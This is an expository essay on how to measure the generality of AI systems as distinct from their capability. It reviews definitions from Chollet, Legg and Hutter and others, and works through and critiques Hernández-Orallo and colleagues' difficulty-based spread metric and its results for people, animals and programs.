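# Measuring how general AI systems are, and whether language models are general-purpose

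## What generality means and how it differs from capability

An AI system's capability is the difficulty of the tasks it can do, and its generality is their variety. A chess engine such as Stockfish can beat every human player but can only play chess. A simple household assistant can set a timer, convert miles into kilometres, spell a word and read out the weather forecast, but it fails at almost anything harder. The engine is far more capable than the assistant, but also much less general. Most people would hesitate to say which is more intelligent, but ranking them on a single scale of intelligence requires an answer.

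François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI's major successes had been special-purpose systems for narrow, well-described tasks. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it, can do a wider range of tasks. The same model can draft a letter, translate a contract and write code. Whether such a model is general, or only does many things unevenly, depends partly on what "general" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

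### Terms

To compare tasks, testers give each one a numerical difficulty. They can base it on the task's properties (such as the number of digits in a sum), the resources a solution needs (such as steps or minutes), or how often other test-takers fail. Capability is how difficult the tasks are that a system can do. Generality is how completely the system covers the tasks up to that difficulty. A program that gets every sum right up to five digits and none beyond has modest capability and, within addition, full generality. A program that gets half the sums right at every length up to ten digits can do some harder sums, but it is less general because it also fails half the easy ones.

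Breadth is the number and variety of domains in which a system performs acceptably. A general-purpose system is one that people can use for many purposes, including ones its developer did not specify. Legislators have written their own definitions of this term. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with known correct outcomes, which testers use to score a system's outputs.

Generalisation is different from both generality and capability. Chollet uses the term for the ability to handle situations that differ from those a system has met before. An image classifier that learned from labelled photographs of cats and dogs generalises if it sorts new photographs correctly, but that is the only task it can do. A tic-tac-toe program that works through every possible position does not generalise in this sense, because no position can be new to it. A thousand such programs bundled together, each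 for a different task, would have considerable breadth without any generalisation.

Chollet's terms make this confusion more likely. He grades generalisation as local (new examples of a known task), broad (a whole category of related tasks, such as driving anywhere) or extreme (entirely new tasks in unfamiliar domains). He reserves "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of human experience. He also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. Success on a task is weaker evidence if the developers already knew about the task and built in what it needed.

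### Three meanings of generality

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) redefine generality as comprehensive performance up to a level of difficulty. The classical idea is that a generally intelligent agent succeeds in all sorts of situations, which no agent with limited resources can do. Under the new definition, an agent that succeeds at every easy task and no hard ones is fully general. They use this definition to derive a formula that scores capability and generality separately, without comparing the agent to a population of others.

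Many writers use "generality" to mean breadth instead. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) defines it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can do.) Under this definition, raising the target makes every system narrower. The definition also counts law, medicine and cookery towards a system's generality if the system reaches the target in each, even if it gets some of the easiest questions wrong. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would count those errors against its generality.

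Generality can also mean the ability to learn. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child can do far fewer things but picks up new ones quickly, so the answer depends on whether one counts present competence or the ability to acquire it. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues firmly for judging generality by how much something learns, not how much it knows. In its example of two newcomers to a town, Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual routes, but she will have trouble driving anywhere else.

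Whether AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as general depends on which meaning of generality is used. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives it the lowest rating for generality above zero because it plays only Go. *If Anyone Builds It* presents it as an advance in generality over Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because the algorithms behind AlphaGo could also play excellent chess and Atari video games. Both descriptions are right, since the first is about the trained program and the second is about the method that trained it, which can learn several games.

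### What one average score leaves out

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. System A solves every task at the five easiest levels and none above them. System B solves half the tasks at every level, because it can do all the tasks in half of the domains and none in the rest. Both score 50%, but that score does not show that system A will handle any easy request and system B will fail half of them.

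More elaborate averages have the same problem. The most ambitious is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which formalises the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent would eventually notice and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test can be described this way.

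Legg and Hutter then take every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Write $V_\mu^\pi$ for the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. There are infinitely many environments, so a plain average is impossible and some must count for more than others. They measure the complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and they let each extra bit halve the weight:

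$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all those environments and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence. The justification for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter regard using it as part of intelligent behaviour, and the weights ensure that an agent that follows it does better on average.

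They apply the formula to two agents much like the engine and the assistant. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because chess takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue earns little everywhere else. The other agent is a crude one that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It picks up at least some regularity in a great many environments, so it has a higher $\Upsilon$ than Deep Blue.

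So the measure heavily rewards breadth, but very different agents can have the same $\Upsilon$. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. An agent that goes from no reward to full reward in a single 10-bit environment therefore raises its $\Upsilon$ by exactly as much as one that does so in 1,024 different 20-bit environments.

$\Upsilon$ also doesn't show how difficult a problem an agent can handle. Legg and Hutter distinguish complexity from difficulty. An environment with very intricate behaviour is complex, but it is easy if it pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They consider a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. They deliberately weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to models of the world, not to solutions to problems.

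The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports considering a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because someone who put most of the weight on complex board games could reverse the comparison with Deep Blue. Also, no one can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every input. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

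### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet's alternative is the fullest statement of generality as learning. He argues that skill at a task shows very little about the system that has it, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. Given a dense enough sample of situations and the right action for each, the table would master any video game, but those stored situations and actions would not help it with a different game.

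OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, was a less extreme case. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it only played a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. Chollet thinks our experience with human chess players misleads us about such programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. We can't infer that ability from the skill of a machine that acquired it in another way.

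He therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some scope of tasks. This measure accounts for the system's priors (what was built into it), its experience (what it has practised on) and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks (how far they depart from what its priors and experience prepared it for). If two systems start with the same priors and reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

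The scope matters because Chollet denies that anything is general in an absolute sense, humans included. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb, which is to go to the farthest remaining point each time. On this view, general intelligence is a spectrum, and anyone who calls a system general has to specify the range of tasks they mean. He adds that a fair test must use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

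The definition is hard to apply as it stands. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) object that Chollet gives no way to quantify generalisation difficulty. They propose a measure that compares the program that solves a new task with the programs in the system's training set, but it works only where someone can write the solution as a program in their format. For a language model trained on much of the public internet, it is hard even to decide which tasks are new. Chollet also concedes that if the only goal is for a system to do a particular task, its performance on that task is the right thing to measure, and how efficiently it learned is irrelevant. Someone choosing an assistant may care much more about the range of tasks it covers than about how efficiently it learned them.

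### Scales of generality

Morris and colleagues put breadth and performance on separate axes of a grid. Performance has five levels above "No AI". Emerging means equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. Competent, Expert and Exceptional mean at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and Superhuman means better than everyone. Breadth has two levels, narrow for systems that do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general for those that do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The general range must include learning new skills, since no developer can prepare a system for every possible use.

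Deep Blue and Stockfish are both narrow on this grid, with Deep Blue rated Exceptional and Stockfish Superhuman. In September 2023, ChatGPT was rated Emerging and general. It was competent at short essays and simple coding, and at the level of an unskilled person for most other things. No general system was rated above Emerging at that date. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count towards generality, whether some are compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too.

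Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees. Anyone forecasting the effects of an AI agent needs to know how narrow or general it is, and two categories, narrow and general, are too few for that. They propose a scale with five levels of generality above zero and rate four systems on that scale.

| Level | What the system can do | Systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
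| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

The objection applies to the grid but less to the definition behind it, because a range of tasks can have any breadth. The finer scale does separate a car that handles everything to do with driving from a program that plays one game. But its top level is no easier to apply, because "majority" has no clear meaning until someone lists the domains of human thought and decides how finely to divide them. The scale also still mixes in capability through words such as "mastery". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the Competent and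 Expert rows of the earlier grid as higher levels of generality, but those rows are levels of performance.

They rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet above the earlier ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, power to affect the world and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, but gave both models the same level for generality. Either the later model was more capable without being more general, or the scale is too coarse to show an increase in generality.

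### The question for language models

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. This exchange is about breadth and performance. It does not address whether a model that solves hard problems can also be trusted with easier ones, or whether ordinary people can use that competence for their own purposes.

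Success rates plotted against difficulty provide evidence about coverage, and scores from many domains provide evidence about breadth. There is less evidence about learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the work of Morris and colleagues, reports large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, attention, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking. Many of the good tests are also public, so their answers may have been in a model's training data.

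Showing that a model is general-purpose takes evidence from users as well as test scores. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert for the pictures it could produce, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most people found it too hard to prompt. Some experiments test this by having users write their own prompts, and one in 2022 found GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, "far from" general-purpose. Other evidence comes from trials that compare people's work with and without a model, and from records of what people use models for.

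## A measure of generality based on task difficulty

The formula Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derive from their definition uses only a system's results on a set of tasks and each task's difficulty, so it works for a single person, animal or program.

### Why evenness across tasks is misleading

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start with two imaginary agents with the same average score. Each attempts six tasks of four questions and gets 15 of the 24 questions right, a mean of 0.625. The even agent gets two or three questions right in every task. The uneven agent gets all four right in three tasks, three right in another and none in the last two. An obvious way to compare them is by the variance of their six scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The even agent's variance is 0.016 and the uneven agent's is 0.203, so the even agent looks more general.

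But the tasks are not equally hard. The uneven agent is consistently good at easy questions, and its success drops sharply as the questions get harder. The even agent is about equally inconsistent at every level of difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort the questions into four domains, the even agent fails every question in one of them. Its six scores looked even only because no task consisted entirely of questions from that domain.

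Variance has other faults. A score of 0.75 on one task may mean something different from 0.75 on another. The result also depends on how the tester groups the questions. If they are not grouped and each is marked right or wrong, the variance is the mean multiplied by one minus the mean. This is about 0.234 for both agents, so it can't distinguish them. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, adds that an agent with scores of 6, 6, 4 and 6 has a higher variance than one with 3, 3, 2 and 3, even though its scores are just doubled. An agent that fails every task has zero variance, so it would count as completely general by this measure.

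### From a performance curve to a score

Suppose that every task has a difficulty $h$, starting from zero for the most trivial. Let $\psi(h)$ be a system's average performance on tasks of difficulty $h$, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. Plotting $\psi(h)$ against $h$ gives the system's performance curve, which the literature calls an agent characteristic curve. Capability, $\Psi$, is the area under it:

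$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Since $\psi$ is a proportion, this area has the same units as difficulty. The program that adds correctly up to five digits, for example, has a capability of five digits. Unlike the average score, capability gives equal weight to every part of the difficulty scale. A system that can do only easy questions scores 90% on a test with 90 easy questions and ten hard ones. Adding more easy questions would raise its score but not its capability.

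The area alone doesn't show where on the scale the successes lie. The next step is therefore to calculate the first moment, $M$, which weights each success by its difficulty:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Dividing $M$ by $\Psi$ gives the average difficulty of the tasks that the system succeeds at, if each level of difficulty counts equally. For a perfect step (full success up to $\Psi$ and none beyond), that average is $\Psi/2$, so $M$ is $\Psi^2/2$. No other curve with the same area has such a small $M$. The only way to change the step while keeping its area is to give up some success on easier tasks and gain the same amount on harder ones. Spread, $S$, measures how far $M$ exceeds this minimum:

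$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$$

The square root puts spread in the same units as difficulty. Generality is the reciprocal of spread, $1/S$. A perfect step has zero spread, so its generality is infinite.

A more intuitive way to think about $S$ is to imagine that a system succeeds at every task below some difficulty threshold and fails at every task above it, and that this threshold varies from one domain or attempt to another. Then $\Psi$ is the average threshold and $S$ is its standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for thresholds that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The same algebra works for any performance curve that never rises as difficulty increases.

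### Four curves with the same capability

The table shows four systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. All four have $\Psi = 5$, and each has an average score of 50% if the tasks are spread evenly over that range.

| Success rate | $M$ | Spread $S$ | Generality $1/S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to difficulty 5, then 0 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Straight decline from 1 to 0 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
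| 0.5 at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0 up to difficulty 5, then 1 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For the third system, $M$ is half the integral of $h$ from 0 to 10, which is 25, so the spread is $\sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} = \sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$. The first and third curves are like those of systems A and B in the earlier 100-task example, so the spread distinguishes two systems that the average score could not.

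Capability and generality can rise together. If a system gains a range of tasks that it always solves, and the rest of its curve shifts to the right by the same amount, $\Psi$ increases and $S$ stays the same. At a fixed capability, generality increases whenever a system trades successes on harder tasks for successes on easier ones. High generality makes a system predictable. A perfectly general system that solves one task also solves every easier one. If two systems are perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can.

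Raw generality is hard to compare across tests because it depends on the unit of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore propose a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1. If the difficulties go from 0 to $q$, a system with the same success rate at every difficulty has a squared spread of $\Psi(q-\Psi)$. The worst possible system, which succeeds only at the hardest tasks, has twice that. The normalised version should therefore be +1 for a perfect step, 0 for a constant success rate and −1 for success only at the hardest tasks. They define it as $\gamma = -s$, where

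$$s = \sqrt{\frac{S^2 - S^2_{\text{constant}}}{S^2_{\text{max}} - S^2_{\text{constant}}}}$$

As printed, this formula fails for every curve that is better than constant, which are the curves of most interest, because it takes the square root of a negative number. For the perfect step in the table, the fraction is (0 − 25)/(50 − 25), or −1. One repair is to drop the square root, which gives $\gamma = 1 - S^2/\big(\Psi(q-\Psi)\big)$. Another is to take the square root of the fraction's absolute value and then restore the sign. Both repairs give the intended values at −1, 0 and +1, but the straight decline scores 0.67 with the first and 0.82 with the second. The paper's definition doesn't specify which one produced the published averages, so the signs of those averages are safer to interpret than their exact sizes.

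### Earlier versions

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) explains the role of difficulty by comparing two pocket calculators. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be very general. An ordinary calculator fails on numbers with too many digits, but it is still general at multiplication because its failures follow from the difficulty of the task.

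Their formula sorts tasks into bands of difficulty, takes the variance of a system's results within each band, adds up the variances and uses the reciprocal of the total as generality:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sum_h \sigma_h^2}$$

A perfect step has no variance in any band, so it gets infinite generality, as it should. But a system that fails every easy task and solves every hard one also has no variance within any band, so this formula would give it infinite generality too. The 2021 measure gives such a system the lowest possible score.

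The spread formula comes from *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a report of working notes that compares it with older ideas from educational testing. Louis Guttman had described tests in which anyone who can answer a question can also answer all the easier ones, so every test-taker's results form a perfect step. Other researchers developed person-fit statistics to find suspicious sets of answers, such as those of a weak candidate who copied some difficult answers from a neighbour, or a very able one who misread easy questions in an unfamiliar language. Generality can be calculated without a statistical model, whereas person-fit statistics check whether a person's answers match the curve that such a model predicts. A perfect step can therefore count as a poor match because it is too regular.

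### Where the difficulties come from

The formula takes difficulty as given, so its result depends on how the tester assigns difficulty. Difficulty is intrinsic if it comes from the task's own properties or the resources a solution needs, and extrinsic if it comes from other test-takers' results. For example, a chess opponent's extrinsic difficulty can be its final score in the tournament, and a video game's can be based on how few programs match a human player at it.

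Extrinsic difficulties are often the only practical option. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo could not find a feature of Atari games, such as their size or the number of opponents, that helped much in predicting their difficulty. They instead used item response theory, a set of statistical models that infer the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together from a table of results. The drawback is that a program's generality then depends on which other programs are in the table. For example, adding many copies of an unusual specialist can make ordinary programs look unusual.

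Extrinsic difficulty can also hide a weakness that all the systems share. If every program in the table fails at the same kind of puzzle, the tester will class those puzzles as hard, and failing them will not lower any program's generality. With intrinsic difficulties, some of those puzzles might be classed as easy, and failing them would lower every program's generality.

A poor intrinsic scale causes the opposite problem. If the chosen property has little to do with what makes a task hard, even a very consistent system will seem to succeed and fail at random. Low measured generality can therefore result from the system itself or from a bad difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this and treat the average generality of a group as a sign of how much of the group's behaviour the difficulty scale explains.

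### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to a wide range of existing and new data, none of it from language models. They said only that such models were reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks.

| Test | Test-takers | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Task | 0.31 | 0.03 |
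| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Task | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 types of neural network | Task | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Task | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers, by neighbours | 419 programs | Task | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers, by tree depth | 419 programs | Task | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Computer chess, 2005 | 12 programs | Opponents' scores | 0.73 | 0.09 |
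| Atari games | 23 programs, human reference | Comparison with human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games | 23 programs, human reference | Ranking | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Unseen video games | 23 programs | Ranking | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranking | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Reference scores | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The table leaves out a second chess tournament, held in Leiden in 2015. The paper's summary gives it the same figures as the letter series, 0.41 and 0.32, but elsewhere the paper describes its average generality as higher than the 2005 tournament's. The summary figures are probably a copying error.

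In the maze test, each person traces a route through a lattice and tries to collect as many yellow dots as possible. Difficulty depends on the size of the maze, how densely the dots are packed and the number of steps needed. The 496 participants had a mean normalised generality of 0.31 across 23 mazes. About 13% scored below zero, which means they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as staying near the middle. With so few mazes per person, some negative scores could also be due to chance. Factor analysis, which looks for common abilities behind a set of scores, found no factor that explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Unlike factor analysis, the spread measure could show that certain individuals were very general.

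In the letter series test, people and programs find the next letter or a missing letter in a sequence. The difficulty of a sequence is the computational effort needed to generate it, based on the length and running time of a program that produces it. The 48 people had a mean normalised generality of 0.45. Two of the 12 programs look for arithmetic progressions. They had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people, because they solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and failed simple series with a different pattern. MagicHaskeller, a general-purpose program not designed for letter series, was near the middle of the human range in both capability and generality.

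Some of the other programs always answered with the same letter. Most of these had low capability and low generality, as they should. The one that always answered "a" looked more general because "a" happened to be the answer to a few of the easy problems, and on a short test, a few lucky answers to easy problems can easily raise measured generality.

In the object recognition test, a distorted image appeared for a tenth of a second, and the test-taker chose which of two undistorted objects it had shown. People were the most capable and the most general group. The correlation between generality and capability was 0.92, but it was based on only eight groups and a narrow range of difficulties. A capable group's curve will look like a step if the test stops before performance falls very far, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the set-up alone might have produced the correlation. The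 results for the least distorted images are more informative. People and macaques always scored above 0.6 on them, and none of the neural networks did.

The rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours to remember. Most of the rats had almost the same success rate however many odours they had to remember, and their mean normalised generality was only 0.28. Researchers usually score this test by the number of correct answers in a row before the first mistake, which assumes that a rat performs perfectly until it reaches a fixed memory capacity. These results do not fit that assumption. Either the rats' memories do not have a sharp limit, or the number of odours is a poor measure of difficulty for them.

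Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. There was at least one exception, a test that compares people with simple programs that learn from rewards. When they pooled its results, the two groups had similar capability and the programs were more general. The averages in the table are a poor guide to which groups are more general, because they depend on the source of difficulty. All the averages based on other test-takers' results are 0.73 or higher, while four of the six based on the tasks themselves are below 0.6, as one would expect if test-takers tend to fail at the same things. The averages therefore do not show that the video-game programs are more general than the people who solved the mazes.

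### Whether capability comes at the cost of generality

One reason to separate the two quantities is to see whether one falls as the other rises. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that the average correlation between people's scores on different tests was 0.78 in a group with low ability but 0.47 in a group with normal ability. More able people seemed to rely less on a single general ability, a pattern that became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. In a 2019 paper, Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in correlations between tasks for two groups of AI systems, the entrants to a video-game competition and some simple programs in small simulated worlds, but did not find it in either group.

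The 2021 results also give it little support. Most of the correlations between capability and normalised generality are close to zero. The only clearly negative one is for programs that sort iris flowers into three species, and it becomes slightly positive with another measure of difficulty. Spearman's claim was about correlations between tests, whereas generality here is based on an individual's spread, so the results don't settle whether he was right about people. They do suggest that a more capable system need not be less general.

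The choice of statistic can matter a lot for AI developers. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had earlier compared programs on Atari games and on the games of the same competition. The more capable programs had much less even scores, with correlations of −0.68 and −0.84 between ability and evenness, so progress seemed to come from specialising. But when they used the steepness of each program's performance curve as a proxy for generality, its correlations with ability were only −0.16 and −0.03. Much of the unevenness was to be expected from programs that do well at easy games and badly at hard ones.

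### Weaknesses of the measure

A tester can change which of two systems counts as more general by changing the difficulty scale. Suppose one system always succeeds up to difficulty 4, succeeds half the time between 4 and 6, and always fails after that. Another succeeds half the time up to difficulty 1.9 and always fails after that. Their spreads are 1 and 0.95, so the second system is slightly more general. If the tester replaces every difficulty with its square root, the tasks stay in the same order of difficulty, but the spreads become about 0.22 and 0.69, which makes the first system about three times as general as the second.

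Hernández-Orallo concedes in a 2018 report that this kind of rescaling changes the area under the curve, but argues that some scales make more sense than others, especially those with units that can be added. One can add reasoning steps, for example, but not positions in a ranking from easiest to hardest. Even among scales with sensible units, several may be reasonable. For the iris programs, one scale of difficulty was the share of a flower's ten nearest neighbours that belonged to a different species, and another was the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. The most general program on the first scale was a type of decision tree, while on the second it was a support vector machine, which is a quite different method.

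The example above also shows that raw generality can favour very weak systems. The second system fails half of even the easiest tasks, yet on the original scale it scores higher than a system that completes every task up to difficulty 4. A system that fails every task has zero spread and therefore infinite generality. Anyone who reports generality needs to report capability too.

Normalising solves part of this problem, since it puts the first system ahead on both scales if the original difficulties run from 0 to 10. But it makes the result depend on the range of difficulties tested. The system that succeeds half the time at every difficulty from 0 to 10 has a normalised generality of 0. If the tester adds tasks with difficulties from 10 to 20 and the system fails them all, its normalised generality rises to 0.67 (using the repair that drops the square root), even though its behaviour on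 the original tasks has not changed.

Multiple-choice tests are also a problem, because a system that guesses between two options will be right about half the time, however hard the question is. Its curve therefore never reaches zero, and the area under it keeps growing as the tester adds harder questions. The 2018 report recommends a pass mark or a maximum difficulty to keep the area finite.

The measure can reveal that a system has gaps, but not where they are. The curve averages over every domain at each level of difficulty, so a system that can do only law and one that can do only chemistry may have identical curves. The measure can also make a large gap look small. If a test has 20 equally common domains and a system solves everything up to difficulty 5 in 19 of them and nothing in the other, its spread is about 1.1 and its normalised generality is 0.95. A system with no missing domains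 and a slightly gradual decline around difficulty 5 could have the same score, but the difference would matter to a hospital if the missing domain were medicine.

Unreliability can also lower a score. One system may always succeed in half the domains and always fail in the others, while another succeeds at random half the time in all of them. Both have a flat curve at 0.5 and the same spread. A user could avoid the first system's weak domains, or run the second one several times and pick a good answer. The 2018 report first classifies each task by whether the system can be expected to succeed often enough (70% of the time, say), then plots only those classifications. The 2021 version plots average performance directly, so it mixes the two kinds of failure unless the tester repeats each task and separates them first.

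### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) use this measure in a broader argument that people who evaluate language models should try to measure generality instead of intelligence. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, and tests meant to measure it don't reliably predict how useful a model will be. For example, the models that score best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are not always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers. This is a reason to doubt that ARC-AGI measures everything users care about, but it doesn't show that user preferences are a better guide to generality.

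Dhar and colleagues identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. The first is that developers should aim for systems that do many tasks, the second is that some fixed set of tasks is enough to represent what matters, and the third is that a real property called intelligence explains success on those tasks. They accept only the first, and argue that it does not depend on the other two. They say people's or models' scores on different tasks may be correlated because the tasks have overlapping demands, so there is no need to assume a single underlying ability.

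The paper illustrates the argument with three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for performance across all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and cannot find one that fits all three sports. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a general athletic ability. But it is not a very informative comparison of the first two approaches, because only the first engineer optimised for polo.

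The mathematics has more serious problems. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. They then argue, correctly, that an average cannot distinguish a model that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest, and that a good evaluation has to consider the shape of the performance curve. By that argument, their first definition is inadequate. They also prove that testing a model on many independent tasks gives a more accurate estimate than testing it on one, with an error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. This is a good reason to use many tasks, but the proof concerns the average, not the shape of the curve.

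For the shape, they give a formula for spread that they credit to the 2021 paper, but it is a different formula:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the model succeeds at, or $M/\Psi$. This version of the spread measures how far the successes are from their own average, whereas the original measures how far they are from being packed at the easy end of the scale. Dhar and colleagues say that a small value means success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline, but the formula doesn't treat easy tasks differently from hard ones. Success only between difficulties 5 and 10 gets the same spread as success only between 0 and 5, about 3.2. Under the original measure, the first is the worst possible curve for a test that runs from 0 to 10, and the second is the best.

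The new formula also penalises capability. For a perfect step at $\Psi$, the average difficulty is $\Psi/2$ and the integral is $\Psi^3/12$. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a spread of about 3.2 and a generality of 0.31. One that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a spread of about 9.1 and a generality of 0.11. The formula therefore rates the second model as much less general, even though it can do everything the first can and also has no gaps. The 2021 formula gives both models a spread of zero. Dhar and colleagues could use that formula instead without weakening their case for looking at the whole performance curve.

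## How language models' success falls as tasks get harder

Several research groups have plotted language models' success rates against difficulty. They measure difficulty by how hard people expect a question to be, by the abilities and knowledge it demands, or by how long a skilled person takes to answer it. The curve's position reflects the model's capability, and the curve's steepness reflects the model's generality.

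### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether language models fail mainly on hard tasks. This question is close to the one behind the measure of generality developed by Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed, who were both on the team. The study covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, which was built by an open scientific collaboration. Some models had only learned to continue text, while others had extra training to follow instructions, often with the help of human ratings.

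| Questions | Content | Basis of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | The most populous city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | Multiple choice, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings |
| Transformations | Practical edits, such as alphabetising a patient's drugs | Length of the texts and amount of change |

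Zhou and colleagues put all five sets on one scale by asking people, most of them not experts, how likely a person was to fail. They then converted each set's difficulties to a score from 0 to 100, the expected percentage of failures for an average person. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and a graduate-level chemistry question scores almost 100. These scores measure expected difficulty, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task.

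The team used 15 natural phrasings for each set of questions and classified the replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant replies include refusals, evasions and text that does not answer the question.

Success fell as expected difficulty rose, so people have some idea of which questions a model will get right. But success was not close to 100% even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the easiest level, after correcting for lucky guesses on the science questions, and the GPT models failed some of the easiest anagrams. The only exception was GPT-4 on science, which was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

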